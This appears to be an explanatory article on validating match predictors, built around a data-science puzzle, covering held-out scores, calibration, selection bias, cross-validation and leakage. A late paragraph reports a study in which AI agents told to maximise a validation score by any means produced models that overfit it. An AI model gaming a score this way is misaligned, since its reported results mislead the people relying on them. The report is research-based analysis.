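# Validating a match predictor on held-out games, and why the team it rates best tends to disappoint

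## How does a record of past matches become a recommended team?

A match predictor is a statistical model that takes the line-ups of two sides and gives the probability that one of them will win. An analyst fits the model to the results of past matches, then tests it on past matches left out of the fitting. If the model does well on the test, the analyst can use it to hold one opponent fixed, rate every team that could face it, and recommend the team with the highest rating.

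The recommended team tends to win less often than the model predicted, even where the model forecasts ordinary matches well. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. It is hard to see in real sport because nobody learns a team's true chance of winning, only the results of the few matches it goes on to play. An invented game with known rules avoids this problem. In the autumn of 2021, ten hobbyists submitted teams for one such game, and at least one of them described in detail how he got from the data to his team and what he expected it to achieve.

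### A puzzle with a known answer

The game belongs to D&D.Sci ("Dungeons and Data Science"), a series of analysis exercises on the discussion site LessWrong. Players receive a synthetic dataset but not the rules that generated it, and must find enough structure in the data to solve a given problem. A follow-up post usually reveals the rules and scores everyone who took part. This makes the series useful for studying predictions, because players commit to their answers before they see the true one.

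The pseudonymous aphyer (2021), in *D&D.Sci 4th Edition*, cast the player as a data specialist newly hired by an e-sports team. The team competes at a fictional video game, "League of Defenders of the Storm", and has an important match the next day. Its members cannot explain the game without burying the newcomer in jargon, so the data will have to do. Three rules are clear:

- Each side picks five characters, and both sides pick at the same time.
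- The two sides may pick the same character.
- No side may pick a character twice.

The task is to choose, from 19 characters, the team of five with the best chance of beating an opposing five. The employers are confident that the opponents will be Dire Druid, Greenery Giant, Phoenix Paladin, Quartz Questant and Tidehollow Tyrant. In *D&D.Sci Scenario Index*, abstractapplic and aphyer rate this puzzle four out of five for complexity and five out of five for quality.

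Players had 65,535 match records to work with. Each covered one past game and listed only who was on each side and which side won, so an analyst had no scores and no measure of how skilled the human players were. All the games came from the "current patch", meaning that the rules stayed the same throughout. The full database held around a million games, but a careless predecessor had opened it in a spreadsheet program that cut it off at row 65,536. The game's matchmaking had grouped the people in the recorded games, so the line-ups show no sign of planning, although some characters were much more popular than others.

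### Why the records need a model

The simplest plan would be to look the answer up: find the past games against this opponent and see which teams won. Counting shows why that fails. The number of ways to choose 5 characters from 19 is

19 × 18 × 17 × 16 × 15 ÷ (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 11,628.

Either side can field any of these teams, which gives 11,628 × 11,628 ordered pairings, or about 135 million. Even if no pairing repeated, 65,535 games would cover only about one pairing in 2,000.

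There are even fewer records of games against the opponent in question. An average team appears about 11 times in a dataset of this size, counting both sides, but one player who commented under aphyer's post searched for the opposing five and found them in only two games. So at least 11,626 of the 11,628 possible answers had no record against this opponent. Including teams that shared four of the five characters raised the count to 352 games, but the added games were against different teams.

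A single result would be weak evidence of a team's strength anyway, because chance affects who wins. Another commenter noticed that one pairing had occurred twice, with a different winner each time. The employers need a probability, which takes many games to measure. Estimating one team's win rate to within about five percentage points takes some 400 games, so doing that for every possible team would take more than 4.6 million, all against the same five characters.

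The records contain many more examples of smaller pieces of a line-up. An average character appears on a given side in about 17,000 of the games, and an average pair of opposing characters meets in about 4,500. To predict an unplayed pairing of line-ups, you have to combine data on pieces like these, and any rule for combining them is a model. Several players used simple models, such as adding up how well each character had done against each of the five opponents. From here on, a predictor is a model fitted to match records that gives one side's probability of winning for any two line-ups, whether or not anyone has played them.

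### From table to ranking

Maxwell Peterson's *An analysis of the Less Wrong D&D.Sci 4th Edition game* (2021) describes the full process of getting from match records to a recommended team. The dataset labels the two sides Green and Blue. Peterson put the employers on Green and the known opponent on Blue, though the puzzle never states which colour the employers will play.

Each game first became a row of 38 yes/no columns, 19 for the characters Green might have picked and 19 for Blue. Each row has ten ones and 28 zeros, along with the game's result. Peterson noted in a comment under aphyer's post that during training the model has "just 38 unnamed columns". Nothing in the table marks Greenery Giant on Green and Greenery Giant on Blue as the same character, so the model has to learn about her separately for each side.

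Peterson then fitted the model using gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts games into groups by a chain of yes/no questions about the columns (is Tidehollow Tyrant on Blue? is Arch-Alligator on Green?) and assigns a number to each group. Gradient boosting, as Chen and Guestrin explain in *XGBoost* (2016), adds these trees one at a time, choosing each to improve the predictions as much as possible. The model's output for a game is the sum of the numbers that all the trees assign to it.

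For a win-or-lose outcome, the usual last step converts that sum, s, into a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−s</sup>). A sum of zero means an even match, and a sum of about 1.13 means a 75.5% chance for Green. Trees are attractive for a game like this because they can pick up combinations. When a question about Arch-Alligator sits below a question about Tidehollow Tyrant, the Alligator can count for more or less depending on whom it faces, and the analyst doesn't have to list such cases beforehand.

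Peterson's code ran for 350 steps, adding a new tree at each. He chose XGBoost, which Chen and Guestrin built, mostly because it is fast and had worked well for him before, and he thought any similar method would have worked too. That still looks reasonable, because *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees with neural networks and large pretrained models on 3,030 tables and found no dominant winner.

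Peterson fitted the trees to most of the games, called the training set. He kept the rest out of the fitting as a validation set, which an analyst uses to measure a predictor's error or to choose between versions of it. A flexible model can match its training games very closely by fitting chance results, such as an upset that would go the other way on a replay, so a good score on those games would prove little. On the validation games, Peterson's model scored 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. He called this "not fantastic", but he doubted that line-ups alone could ever predict a game between people with much precision.

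Peterson used the predictor to rate each of the 11,628 teams that Green could field. These teams are the candidates, meaning the options that the search may recommend. He generated one row per candidate, changing the Green columns each time and keeping the same five opponents in the Blue columns. He then ran all the rows through the model and sorted them by predicted chance of winning. This is an exhaustive search, which rates every candidate and takes the one with the highest rating. A computer can make 11,628 predictions quickly, and the search always finds the candidate that the predictor rates highest.

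Most candidates looked poor. Fewer than 700 of them, about 6%, had a better than even chance against this opponent, which surprised Peterson, and only 132 reached 60%. These were the five at the top:

| Rank | Green team | Predicted chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arch-Alligator, Greenery Giant, Landslide Lord, Nullifying Nightmare, Phoenix Paladin | 75.5% |
| 2 | Arch-Alligator, Landslide Lord, Nullifying Nightmare, Phoenix Paladin, Rock-n-Roll Ranger | 75.0% |
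| 3 | Arch-Alligator, Landslide Lord, Phoenix Paladin, Rock-n-Roll Ranger, Warrior of Winter | 74.8% |
| 4 | Arch-Alligator, Blaze Boy, Landslide Lord, Phoenix Paladin, Rock-n-Roll Ranger | 73.8% |
| 5 | Arch-Alligator, Greenery Giant, Landslide Lord, Nullifying Nightmare, Oil Ooze | 72.6% |

The first team, with a predicted 75.5% chance of winning, became the recommendation. It was less than a percentage point ahead of the third, and the tenth still had 71.2%. Peterson suspected that 75.5% was, if anything, a little low, because teams with high predictions had won somewhat more of the validation games than the model predicted. He suggested that 78% might be more accurate.

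### Questioning the model instead of the data

It bothered Peterson that Arch-Alligator appears in 87% of the 132 teams that reached 60%, when a character picked at random would appear in 26%. To find out what was so good about it, he drew 1,400 random teams for Green and 1,400 for Blue and had the model predict all of the nearly two million games between them. He then averaged the predictions for each pair of opposing characters, with roughly 140,000 predicted games per pair. In the resulting chart, Nullifying Nightmare was the strongest character overall, and Blaze Boy, Greenery Giant and Tidehollow Tyrant were also well above the rest.

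Arch-Alligator's win rate was close to 50% in most match-ups, and below 50% against most of the five characters it was supposed to help defeat. Peterson guessed that it worked well in combination, either with particular teammates or against a particular pairing on the other side, but said he might have made a mistake. He did not investigate further, because the answers were due in two days and he had already spent the afternoon on the post.

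Those two million games are about thirty times as many as the dataset contains, and nobody ever played them. Peterson called this surrogate analysis, in which the analyst trains a model on the data and then examines the model instead of the data. He said the benefit is that "you can ask the model questions you couldn't ask the data directly", and with 135 million possible pairings, those include almost every interesting question. The danger is that a bad model will "lead you into strange places that don't correspond to reality". He thought the outcome depended on how far the patterns in the recorded games carry over to line-ups missing from the records. The surrogate can be a great help if they carry over, but its answers about the missing line-ups will be bad if those line-ups are totally different from the recorded ones.

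This describes the tradeoff fairly, and Peterson had taken the usual precaution against the danger. He had tested the model on held-out games, and the results gave him no reason to think the model was bad. But he couldn't check the recommendation itself, because he had no games between the top-rated team and this opponent to compare with the 75.5%. His one attempt to understand why the model favoured the team had left him puzzled.

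He submitted the team anyway. On 5 October 2021 the puzzle's author published the hidden rules and the results of simulating each submitted team against the opponent. Peterson's team won 62.05% of its games.

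## What does a score on held-out matches establish?

A held-out score measures a predictor's average error over many ordinary games. That average can be very accurate while individual predictions are badly wrong, so Peterson's test may have been sound even though his recommended team disappointed.

### Why the training games cannot supply the score

A lookup table is a very crude predictor. It stores all 65,535 pairings of line-ups with their results and returns the recorded winner for any stored pairing. Its accuracy on the training set would be close to 100%, because it would fail only where a pairing occurred twice with different winners. It would have to guess on new pairings, so its accuracy there would be about 50%.

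Flexible models can come close to this. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained neural networks directly on the examples they then used for scoring. Every network got 100% on two image tasks and at least 98.9% on three language tasks. When the researchers kept the scoring examples out of training, the same networks' average accuracies ranged from 54% to 95%.

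### The argument for holding games out

Suppose an analyst counts a loss of 1 for each game the predictor gets wrong and 0 for each game it gets right. The predictor's true error is its average loss over all the games that the source could produce. The analyst cannot observe this, but can estimate it from held-out games if three premises hold:

1. **Same source.** The held-out games arise in the same way as the games that the analyst wants to predict, with the same rules and the same mix of line-ups.
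2. **No use in fitting.** The held-out games have had no influence on the predictor.
3. **Independence.** The result of one held-out game carries no information about the luck in another.

If the held-out games played no part in fitting, the predictor can be treated as a fixed rule when it is scored on them. If they are also random draws from the same source as the games that define the true error, the expected loss on each game equals the true error, and so does the expected average over all of them. The held-out score is therefore unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average. Independence between games also makes the score more precise as the number of games grows, because chance errors tend to cancel.

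This argument holds even if the model is complicated or wrong, or if nobody understands it. It applies equally to 350 boosted trees and a coin toss. It also fits the invented game, because all the records come from one patch and one matchmaking system. In real sport, rules change and the same players keep returning, so an analyst has to divide the records more carefully.

### Scoring a set of predictions

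Accuracy is the share of games won by the side the predictor favoured. It is easy to understand but ignores most of the information in the forecast, since a predicted 51% chance of winning counts the same as a 99% chance.

Log loss uses the probability itself. For each game, the analyst takes the probability that the predictor gave to the side that actually won, and then takes minus the natural logarithm of that number. The log loss is the average over all games, and lower is better. A 75.5% forecast costs 0.28 if the favoured side wins and 1.41 if it loses, while a 99% forecast costs 0.01 or 4.61. Answering 50% every time gives a log loss of 0.693. If a side's true chance is q and the predictor gives it p, the expected loss is

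−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = q. In the long run, then, a predictor cannot improve its log loss by exaggerating or hedging.

Peterson's 0.79 was an AUC ("area under the curve"). If one game that Green won and one that Green lost are picked at random, the AUC is the probability that the predictor gave Green the higher chance in the game Green won, with ties counting as half. The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every one of them would ruin the forecasts but leave the AUC unchanged.

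Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. To check it, an analyst sorts the held-out games into bands by their predictions and compares each band's average prediction with the share of games that Green won. The figures in this table are invented, but they follow the pattern that Peterson found in his validation games, where low predictions were too high and high predictions were too low:

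| Predicted chance for Green | Games | Average prediction | Share Green won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 1,000 | 15% | 11% |
| 20–40% | 3,500 | 31% | 28% |
| 40–60% | 4,107 | 50% | 50% |
| 60–80% | 3,500 | 69% | 72% |
| 80–100% | 1,000 | 85% | 89% |

With 1,000 games in the top band, luck would typically move the observed share by about one point, so a gap of four points very probably reflects a fault in the predictor. Good calibration isn't enough, though. If Green wins half of all games, a predictor that gives 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing a team.

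An AUC of 0.79 means that Peterson's predictor put 79% of such pairs of games in the right order. It does not measure the share of forecasts that were right, or whether the predictor's 75.5% forecasts came true 75.5% of the time. Whether 0.79 is good depends on how much luck the game contains. If the true chances in the recorded games were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a predictor that knew them all exactly would have an AUC of 0.83, but if they were spread evenly from 20% to 80%, its AUC would be only 0.70. We therefore can't tell from the AUC alone whether Peterson's predictor was close to the best that line-ups allow or missed a good deal.

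Most of the pairs of matches compared in an AUC involve two different opponents. A predictor can order many of these pairs correctly just by distinguishing strong line-ups from weak ones. Peterson's search required the narrower ability to order Green teams correctly against one particular Blue team.

### How precise the score is

Peterson wrote only that he trained on "most of the games". Suppose he kept back a fifth, or 13,107 games, and the predictor picked the winner in 70% of them. The standard error, which is the typical distance between such a score and the truth, is

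√(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 13,107) ≈ 0.004,

or 0.4 percentage points. A range of two standard errors either side contains the truth about 95% of the time, so the true accuracy is very probably between 69.2% and 70.8%. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, and halving it takes four times as many. With only 100 held-out games, the range would be about 9 points either side.

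The analyst can't use held-out games to fit the model, which is a drawback when records are scarce. Cross-validation reduces this problem. In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst randomly divides the records into k equal parts, called folds. With ten folds, a common choice, the analyst fits a model to nine, scores it on the tenth, and repeats this until every fold has been held out once. The estimate is the average of the ten scores.

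The analyst then fits the final model to all the records. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary linear regression, the cross-validation average is a better estimate of the average error of models fitted to many datasets of the same size than of the final model's own error. In their setting, cross-validating a second dataset with the same inputs but freshly drawn outcomes would be just as informative about the first model's error.

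The usual standard error is also too small for cross-validation. Each record is used for both fitting and scoring, so the errors are correlated, but the usual formula treats them as independent. In one simulation by Bates and colleagues, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and they would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended rate.

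That simulation had 90 observations and 1,000 input columns, a much harder case than 65,535 games and 38 columns. The gap between the two kinds of error becomes negligible as the number of records grows and the model stays the same size, so it is probably a minor concern here. A single split like Peterson's avoids the gap, as long as the analyst does not refit the tested model to all the games afterwards.

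### What happens when the validation set picks the model

The argument for holding games out applies to a single predictor fixed in advance, but analysts usually try several. They vary settings known as hyperparameters, such as the number and depth of the trees, and keep whichever version does best on the validation set. A version can come first because it is better or because it was luckier on those particular games, so the winner's score tends to overstate how good it is.

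*Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) gives a simple case. Suppose K versions are equally good, and their scores are independent and each as likely to be above the truth as below it. Then the chance that at least one score is too high is 1 − (1/2)<sup>K</sup>, which is 99.9% for ten versions.

The size of the bias has a limit, which takes a few lines to derive. Let Z<sub>i</sub> be the validation accuracy of version i minus its true accuracy, measured on n independent games. Each game contributes either 0 or 1 to the accuracy. For averages of this kind, a standard result called Hoeffding's lemma gives, for any positive number λ,

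E[e<sup>λZ<sub>i</sub></sup>] ≤ e<sup>λ²/8n</sup>,

where E means the expected value. Let M be the largest of the K values Z<sub>i</sub>. Since e<sup>λM</sup> is one of the K terms e<sup>λZ<sub>i</sub></sup>, and all of them are positive, it cannot exceed their sum. Its expected value is therefore at most K e<sup>λ²/8n</sup>. The expected value of λM is never more than the logarithm of the expected value of e<sup>λM</sup>, so

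E[M] ≤ (ln K) ÷ λ + λ ÷ 8n.

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(8n ln K), which gives

E[M] ≤ √(ln K ÷ 2n).

The winning version's luck cannot exceed M, so this also limits how much its score overstates its ability on average. With 1,000 versions and 13,107 games, the limit is 1.6 percentage points. Trying a million versions raises it only to 2.3 points, because the logarithm grows slowly. The number of games matters much more. With 100 games, the limit for 1,000 versions is nearly 19 points.

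*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses a related bound that covers every version at once. For 1,000 versions and 13,107 games, there is at least a 95% chance that every score is within 2.0 points of its true value.

Both bounds assume that the analyst fixed the list of versions before seeing any validation scores. In practice people look at a score, change something and try again. K then has to include the versions they might have tried as well as the ones they did, so it can become enormous. Peterson worked this way, retraining his model repeatedly until he was "sick of dinking with" it.

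### Getting an honest score for the winner

The standard remedy is to keep a third set of records, the test set, and use it only once, after making every choice between models. The winning version is fixed by then, so the original argument applies to it again. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, say that the test set should ideally stay in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. If the analyst dislikes the test score and goes back to improve the model, the test set becomes another validation set. For a series of contests between models, *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends having several test sets and using each as a validation set after its round.

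When a dataset is too small for a third set, the usual substitute is nested cross-validation. An outer loop sets one fold aside. An inner cross-validation does all the tuning on the remaining records, and the tuned model predicts the fold that was set aside. This repeats for every outer fold, so no record helps tune the model that predicts it.

Varma and Simon tested this on at least 1,000 generated datasets of 40 samples each. Each sample had 6,000 random numbers, standing in for gene measurements, and a label unrelated to them, so every classifier had a true error of 50%. The average error estimated by ordinary cross-validation was 37.8% for one kind of tuned classifier and 41.7% for another. In more than a fifth of the datasets, the estimate was over 20 percentage points too low.

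Nested cross-validation gave 54.2% for the first kind, which is slightly pessimistic. Varma and Simon attributed the difference to fitting on 39 samples instead of 40, but an extra sample doesn't improve predictions when the data contain no pattern to learn. More likely, removing one sample from a balanced set of 40 leaves its class outnumbered 19 to 20, which tilts the prediction towards the other class.

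The bias was much smaller on more typical data. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) compared tuning once on all the data before cross-validating with tuning afresh within each fold. On 13 benchmark datasets, tuning once made error rates look 0.02 to 1.19 points too low.

Too much tuning can also make the model itself worse. Cawley and Talbot tuned models on 1,000 small synthetic datasets of 64 records. On average, the cross-validation error kept falling as tuning went on, but the true error began to rise after about 30 to 40 steps. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, looked for this effect in tuning runs from seven earlier studies, excluding runs in which tuning had barely helped at any point. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no such loss. In about 10%,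 the final settings were worse than the first or default ones.

In the datasets examined most closely, which had between 500 and 5,000 records, the risk was higher for XGBoost, the software Peterson used, than for a simple linear method. Larger datasets and repeated cross-validation both reduced the risk. Peterson had 65,535 games, so the risk there was much lower.

### How much harm reuse does in practice

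The largest body of evidence comes from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. Entrants can submit predictions many times and see their score on a public part of the test data, but a private part decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores across 120 contests. Some contests had tens of thousands of submissions, which gave entrants many chances to fit the public part by luck. The two scores still agreed closely, and any overfitting typically inflated public accuracy by less than one percentage point.

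The exceptions mostly broke one of the premises or had very little test data. In one contest, the public and private parts of the data differed because of how they were split. Another had about 4,000 test examples, but they came from only seven people and so were far from independent. A third had only 90 examples in its public test set. Roelofs and colleagues suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, though they wanted broader evidence before making that a general rule. They also suspected that differences between the test data and later data are a more pressing problem than reuse of the test data.

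In 2026, Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect more directly. They trained 36,000 models and deliberately chose hyperparameters on the test set, trying 30 configurations in each run. This inflated average accuracy by 0.08 to 2.81 points compared with choosing on a validation set. The inflation was below 0.2 points for every network on an image task with 60,000 examples in total, and at least 1.26 points for every network on a language task with 2,767. When every network was tuned on the test set, their ranking barely changed. Tuning all the models this way is therefore less of a problem for finding out which is better than for getting an accurate score.

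AI agents can now run long tuning searches on their own. Bertran and colleagues had agents based on Anthropic's Claude develop models for eight tasks, using feedback from a validation set. They condensed each strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave it to a fresh agent without access to the validation data. The fresh agent largely matched the original results, so most of the gains cannot have come from memorising quirks of the validation set. But when they gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 saved models did more than 10% better on the validation set than on other held-out data.

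Other results from 2026 are also less reassuring than the Kaggle record. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) examined agents that revise themselves repeatedly and reuse one evaluation set to decide which revisions to keep. With 2,000 evaluation examples, picking the best-scoring of several candidates led to 75 false promotions, and nearly 20% of the accepted revisions brought no real improvement. With 10,000 examples, there were still 71 false promotions.

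Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied leaderboards that score several criteria at once. They proved that the test-set size needed in the worst case can grow much faster when there are many criteria, because many more submissions can count as the best at something. They also deliberately attacked four language-model benchmarks. When they saw scores for separate tasks, their entry took an undeserved first place on the reused data in 95% of trials on average, compared with 49% when they saw only an overall score. It is still unknown how often ordinary work runs into the same problem. An analyst who tunes a match predictor while watching separate scores for every character and opponent should be more cautious than one who watches a single score.

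With many thousands of validation games and some tuning by hand, as in Peterson's work, the evidence suggests that reusing the validation games inflates accuracy by about a point or less. His 0.79 was probably close to what his model would score on new games.

### The claim that a good score supports

A good held-out score shows only that the predictor's average loss, over games that arise in the same way as the recorded ones, is very probably within a known margin of the score. The average weights each kind of game by how often it occurs. The puzzle's five opponents appear together in only two records, so a predictor that got every game against them wrong would lose at most 0.003 percentage points of average accuracy. The validation set in the example above can't measure accuracy more finely than 0.8 percentage points.

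Every prediction that Peterson ranked was for a game against this one team, and counting games against similar opponents helps only a little. A validation set with a fifth of the records would contain about 70 of the 352 games against teams with at least four of the five characters. If the predictor got 70% of those right, its true accuracy on such games could still be about 11 percentage points higher or lower.

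## How should match records be divided so that the score means something?

Peterson could safely hold out games at random because the puzzle's rules never changed. A match history may cover several seasons in which players, teams and rules change. If an analyst shuffles the records before dividing them, a predictor can score well on the held-out games and still predict next month's matches poorly.

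### Three ways to divide a history

A random split assigns each match to the training or validation set by lot. Both sets then cover the same months and mostly the same players, so the score estimates the error on other matches from that period. The games that the spreadsheet program cut off in the puzzle are matches of this kind. Forecasting next month's fixtures or rating a new team is a different task, and each needs its own split:

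| Split | What the analyst holds out | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Matches chosen by lot | Error on other matches from the same period and players |
| By date | All matches after a cut-off | Error on future matches, including any effect of changes in form, membership and rules |
| By team or player | Every match involving certain teams or players | Error on teams or players that are new to the predictor |

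All three hold out matches that people chose to play, so none of them tests a team that a search picked for its high rating.

Splitting by team or player uses up a lot of data, because every match has two sides. If 20 teams each play one another once, they play 190 matches. Holding out four teams leaves 120 matches for training. Another 64 are between a held-out team and one of the other 16, and only six are between two held-out teams. Splitting by player uses up even more. If each match has ten players and a tenth of all players are held out, only about 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35%, of the matches include no held-out player.

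### How much the choice of split changes the score

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared random validation with validation on later data, using 14 datasets with genuine dates. Random validation gave an AUC that was 0.023 higher on average. The difference was close to zero on data that changed little over time.

The overestimate can be larger when records arrive in batches. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes a model that ranked lines of code by how soon programmers would remove them. The model put 83% of pairs in the right order when the researchers divided the lines by file, but only about 75% when they kept together all the lines a programmer had added in one batch, and 72% when they tested the model forward in time. Lines from one batch tend to be removed at about the same time, and dividing by file had put lines from the same batch in both the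 training and test sets.

For esports, the best evidence comes from professional *League of Legends*. Guan and Tung (2026), in *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes*, predicted games from each team's lasting strength and recent results. They had 5,135 games from 2024 to 2026 and tested the same model with two ways of dividing them by date. In one test, they trained it on the oldest 80% of games and scored it on the newest 20%. In the other, they refitted it before every game, using only the games that had finished by then.

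| | Single cut-off | Refitted before every game |
|---|---|---|
| Games scored | 912 | 4,605 |
| Brier score | 0.2261 | 0.2208 |
| Calibration slope | 0.81 | 0.978 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and predicting 50% every time gives 0.25. By this measure, the model's advantage over guessing was about 22% larger in the second test. A calibration slope below 1 means the forecasts were too extreme. With a slope of 0.81, a forecast of 75% should have been roughly 71%.

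The two tests used different games, so their results don't show that the model goes stale without refitting. Guan and Tung also scored up-to-date forecasts on 907 games for which a betting market had quoted prices. That market opened in October 2025, so these games came from nearly the same months as the 912. The slope was 0.77, no better than with a single cut-off. The overconfidence therefore seems to come mostly from something about the recent games, and refitting did not remove it. An analyst who tests on only one period can't tell how typical that period is.

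Guan and Tung's scores also leave out most newcomers. They dropped 115 of the 1,027 games in the newest 20% because a team had not yet appeared on the side it was playing. Splitting by date does not by itself show how a predictor handles new teams.

### Leakage in match data

Leakage is training information that would not be available when somebody uses the predictor. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines it relative to the time of the prediction, the target population and the intended use. The same column can therefore be legitimate in one predictor and a leak in another.

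Player ratings are a common way for a match's result to leak into the data used to predict it. Suppose that ten players enter a match, each having won 5 of 10 earlier games with their chosen character. Their records are equal, so they don't help predict the winner. If the analyst downloads the win rates after the match, each winner has 6 out of 11 (54.5%) and each loser has 5 out of 11 (45.5%), so the side with the higher average is always the winner. Splitting by date will not fix this, because the win rates for the held-out matches also include those matches' results. The analyst has to work out each rating as it stood before the match.

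This may have happened in *Using Machine Learning to Predict Game Outcomes Based on Player-Champion Experience* (Do, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which predicted the winners of recent *League of Legends* matches partly from each player's win rate that season with their chosen character. It reports 75.1% accuracy and puts most earlier pre-match predictors at around 55–60%. The paper describes no step that removes the match being predicted from the win rates. If the rates included it, some of the improvement is leakage. The size of any leak is hard to judge, because players averaged 59 games that season with their character, and one result changes such a record very little. *Win probability estimation for strategic decision-making in esports* (Jalovaara, 2024) lists another pre-match predictor with 72.1% accuracy on 87,743 matches, so a score in the seventies doesn't prove that there was a leak.

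Statistics recorded during the match leak much more. If an analyst adds a column for towers destroyed, and winners typically destroy nine and losers three, the column nearly gives away the result. But it will be empty when the analyst needs a forecast for tomorrow's match. In Guan and Tung's data, the final difference in gold between the teams had an AUC of 0.999 on its own, and the difference after 15 minutes had an AUC of 0.781. Using the 15-minute difference would be a leak in a pre-match forecast but proper in one made at minute 20.

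Wrong timestamps can have a similar effect. The start times in one of Guan and Tung's sources were off by up to several hours, so they used the first frame of recorded play as the start of each game. If they had used start times that were too late, they might have compared their model with betting prices from after the result was known, which would have made the market's predictions look perfect.

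Games in one series share circumstances that nobody records, such as a player's illness. Suppose that on any given day these circumstances give one of two equal teams an 80% chance in every game, and that they favour each team equally often. A predictor that knows only the teams can do no better than 50% on a new series. Now suppose that a random split puts game one in training and game two in validation. A flexible model that has memorised the winner of game one will be right about game two with probability

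0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The extra 18 points disappear when the model predicts games from a new series, so all games from a series should go in the same set. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards, gives the same advice for medical data, where all of a patient's samples should be on one side of the split. *A Frequency-Aware Dual-Stream Deep Learning Framework for Athlete Workload Monitoring* applies it to sport by keeping each athlete's season in one set, because the study's 28-game windows would otherwise cross the split. The result of game one is a fair input for forecasting game two only if the forecast will be made after game one has finished.

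### When the rules change

Suppose a character wins 60% of its games until an update weakens it, and 40% afterwards. The analyst has records from both periods and includes the game version as a column. With a random split, the model learns to predict wins for the character before the update and losses afterwards, so it is right 60% of the time in both periods. On the day of the update, though, the model would have been trained only on the old records, so it would have kept predicting wins and been right 40% of the time.

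*League of Legends* gets an update every two to three weeks, according to Jalovaara. Some changes also alter what the columns in the match records mean. Before 2026 the blue side in professional games always picked the first character, but teams can now choose side and draft order separately. Records from before the change can't show how much of blue's advantage came from picking first, because blue never picked second. In Guan and Tung's single cut-off test, the model was trained only on games up to 2025, so it had no estimate for the effect of first pick.

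An analyst can test a predictor against such changes by holding out whole versions of the game. *Beyond the Meta* (Pedrassoli Chitayat, Block and colleagues, 2023) did this with 61,254 professional matches of *Dota 2*, a similar game, keeping the two latest versions out of training. One of those versions introduced a new character. The model described characters by their abilities instead of their names, and it did about as well on the new versions as on unseen matches from the old ones.

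This is only weak evidence that a predictor of winners would still work after an update. The model predicted the number of kills, and one of its inputs was the length of the match, which nobody knows beforehand. A comparison model that used characters' names also lost very little accuracy, but its predictions hardly depended on the line-ups. They were nearly the same as those of a model given only the match length, so changes to the characters could not make them much worse.

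### Mirrored records

If neither side has a built-in advantage, any match can be recorded twice, with the line-ups swapped and the result reversed in the second record. This doubles the number of rows and teaches the model that the sides are equivalent, but it adds no new matches. A careless split can also put one copy of a match in the training set and the other in the held-out set.

Adding a mirror image of each game would turn the puzzle's 65,535 games into 131,070 rows. If the analyst holds out a fifth of the rows at random, the validation set has 26,214. Each validation row has a chance of 104,856 ÷ 131,069, or 80%, of having its twin in training, so about 21,000 validation rows would be mirror images of training rows.

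How much this matters depends on how the analyst codes the line-ups. Let **a** and **b** be lists of 19 zeros and ones showing which characters sides A and B picked. One option is to use the difference, **d** = **a** − **b**, which is 1 for a character that only A has, −1 for one that only B has and 0 otherwise. Logistic regression gives each character a weight. With no constant term favouring either side, A's predicted chance is

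p = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−w·d</sup>),

where w·d is the sum of the weights multiplied by the entries of **d**. The mirrored row has −**d** in place of **d**, so its prediction is 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>w·d</sup>) = 1 − p. If A won, the original row has a log loss of −ln p. The mirrored row records a loss for the side listed first, and its log loss is −ln(1 − (1 − p)), which is also −ln p. The two are equal whatever the weights, and the same holds if B won. For this model, the mirrored copy is simply the same record again, and four-fifths of the validation score would really be a training score.

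Peterson's 38 columns, 19 for each side, make the leak much weaker. A row and its twin differ in 20 of the 38 columns if the two sides share no characters, while two unrelated games differ in about 15 on average if all characters are equally popular. Memorising one copy therefore gives the model little direct help with the other.

Logistic regression shows this exactly. Each training row adjusts the weights of the columns where it has a one, so it directly changes another row's prediction only through the ones they share. A row shares all ten ones with an exact copy of itself. It shares none with its mirrored twin unless both sides picked the same character, and then the twin pushes the prediction the wrong way because its result is the opposite.

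The leak returns if the analyst builds the symmetry into the model or averages the predictions from both orientations to make the final forecast. In either case, a mirrored copy of the match that the model memorised in training directly affects the forecast.

In a comment under *D&D.Sci 4th Edition*, a player called simon said that Peterson's code recommended a different team when he swapped the sides in every record, so he merged the original and swapped files and doubled the row numbers at which the code divided training from validation. He didn't say how he ordered the rows. If all the swapped records came after the originals, a validation set made from the last fifth of the rows would contain only games whose originals were in training. If each swapped record came directly after its original, almost no game would have copies in both sets. The code used separate columns for each side,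 so any overlap probably did little harm.

Roth put exact copies of test rows into the training data and measured how far the AUC rose. The models that can memorise individual records gained the most. At a duplication rate of 10%, the average rise divided by its standard deviation across datasets was 0.44 for logistic regression, 0.78 for XGBoost and 1.11 for a single unrestricted decision tree.

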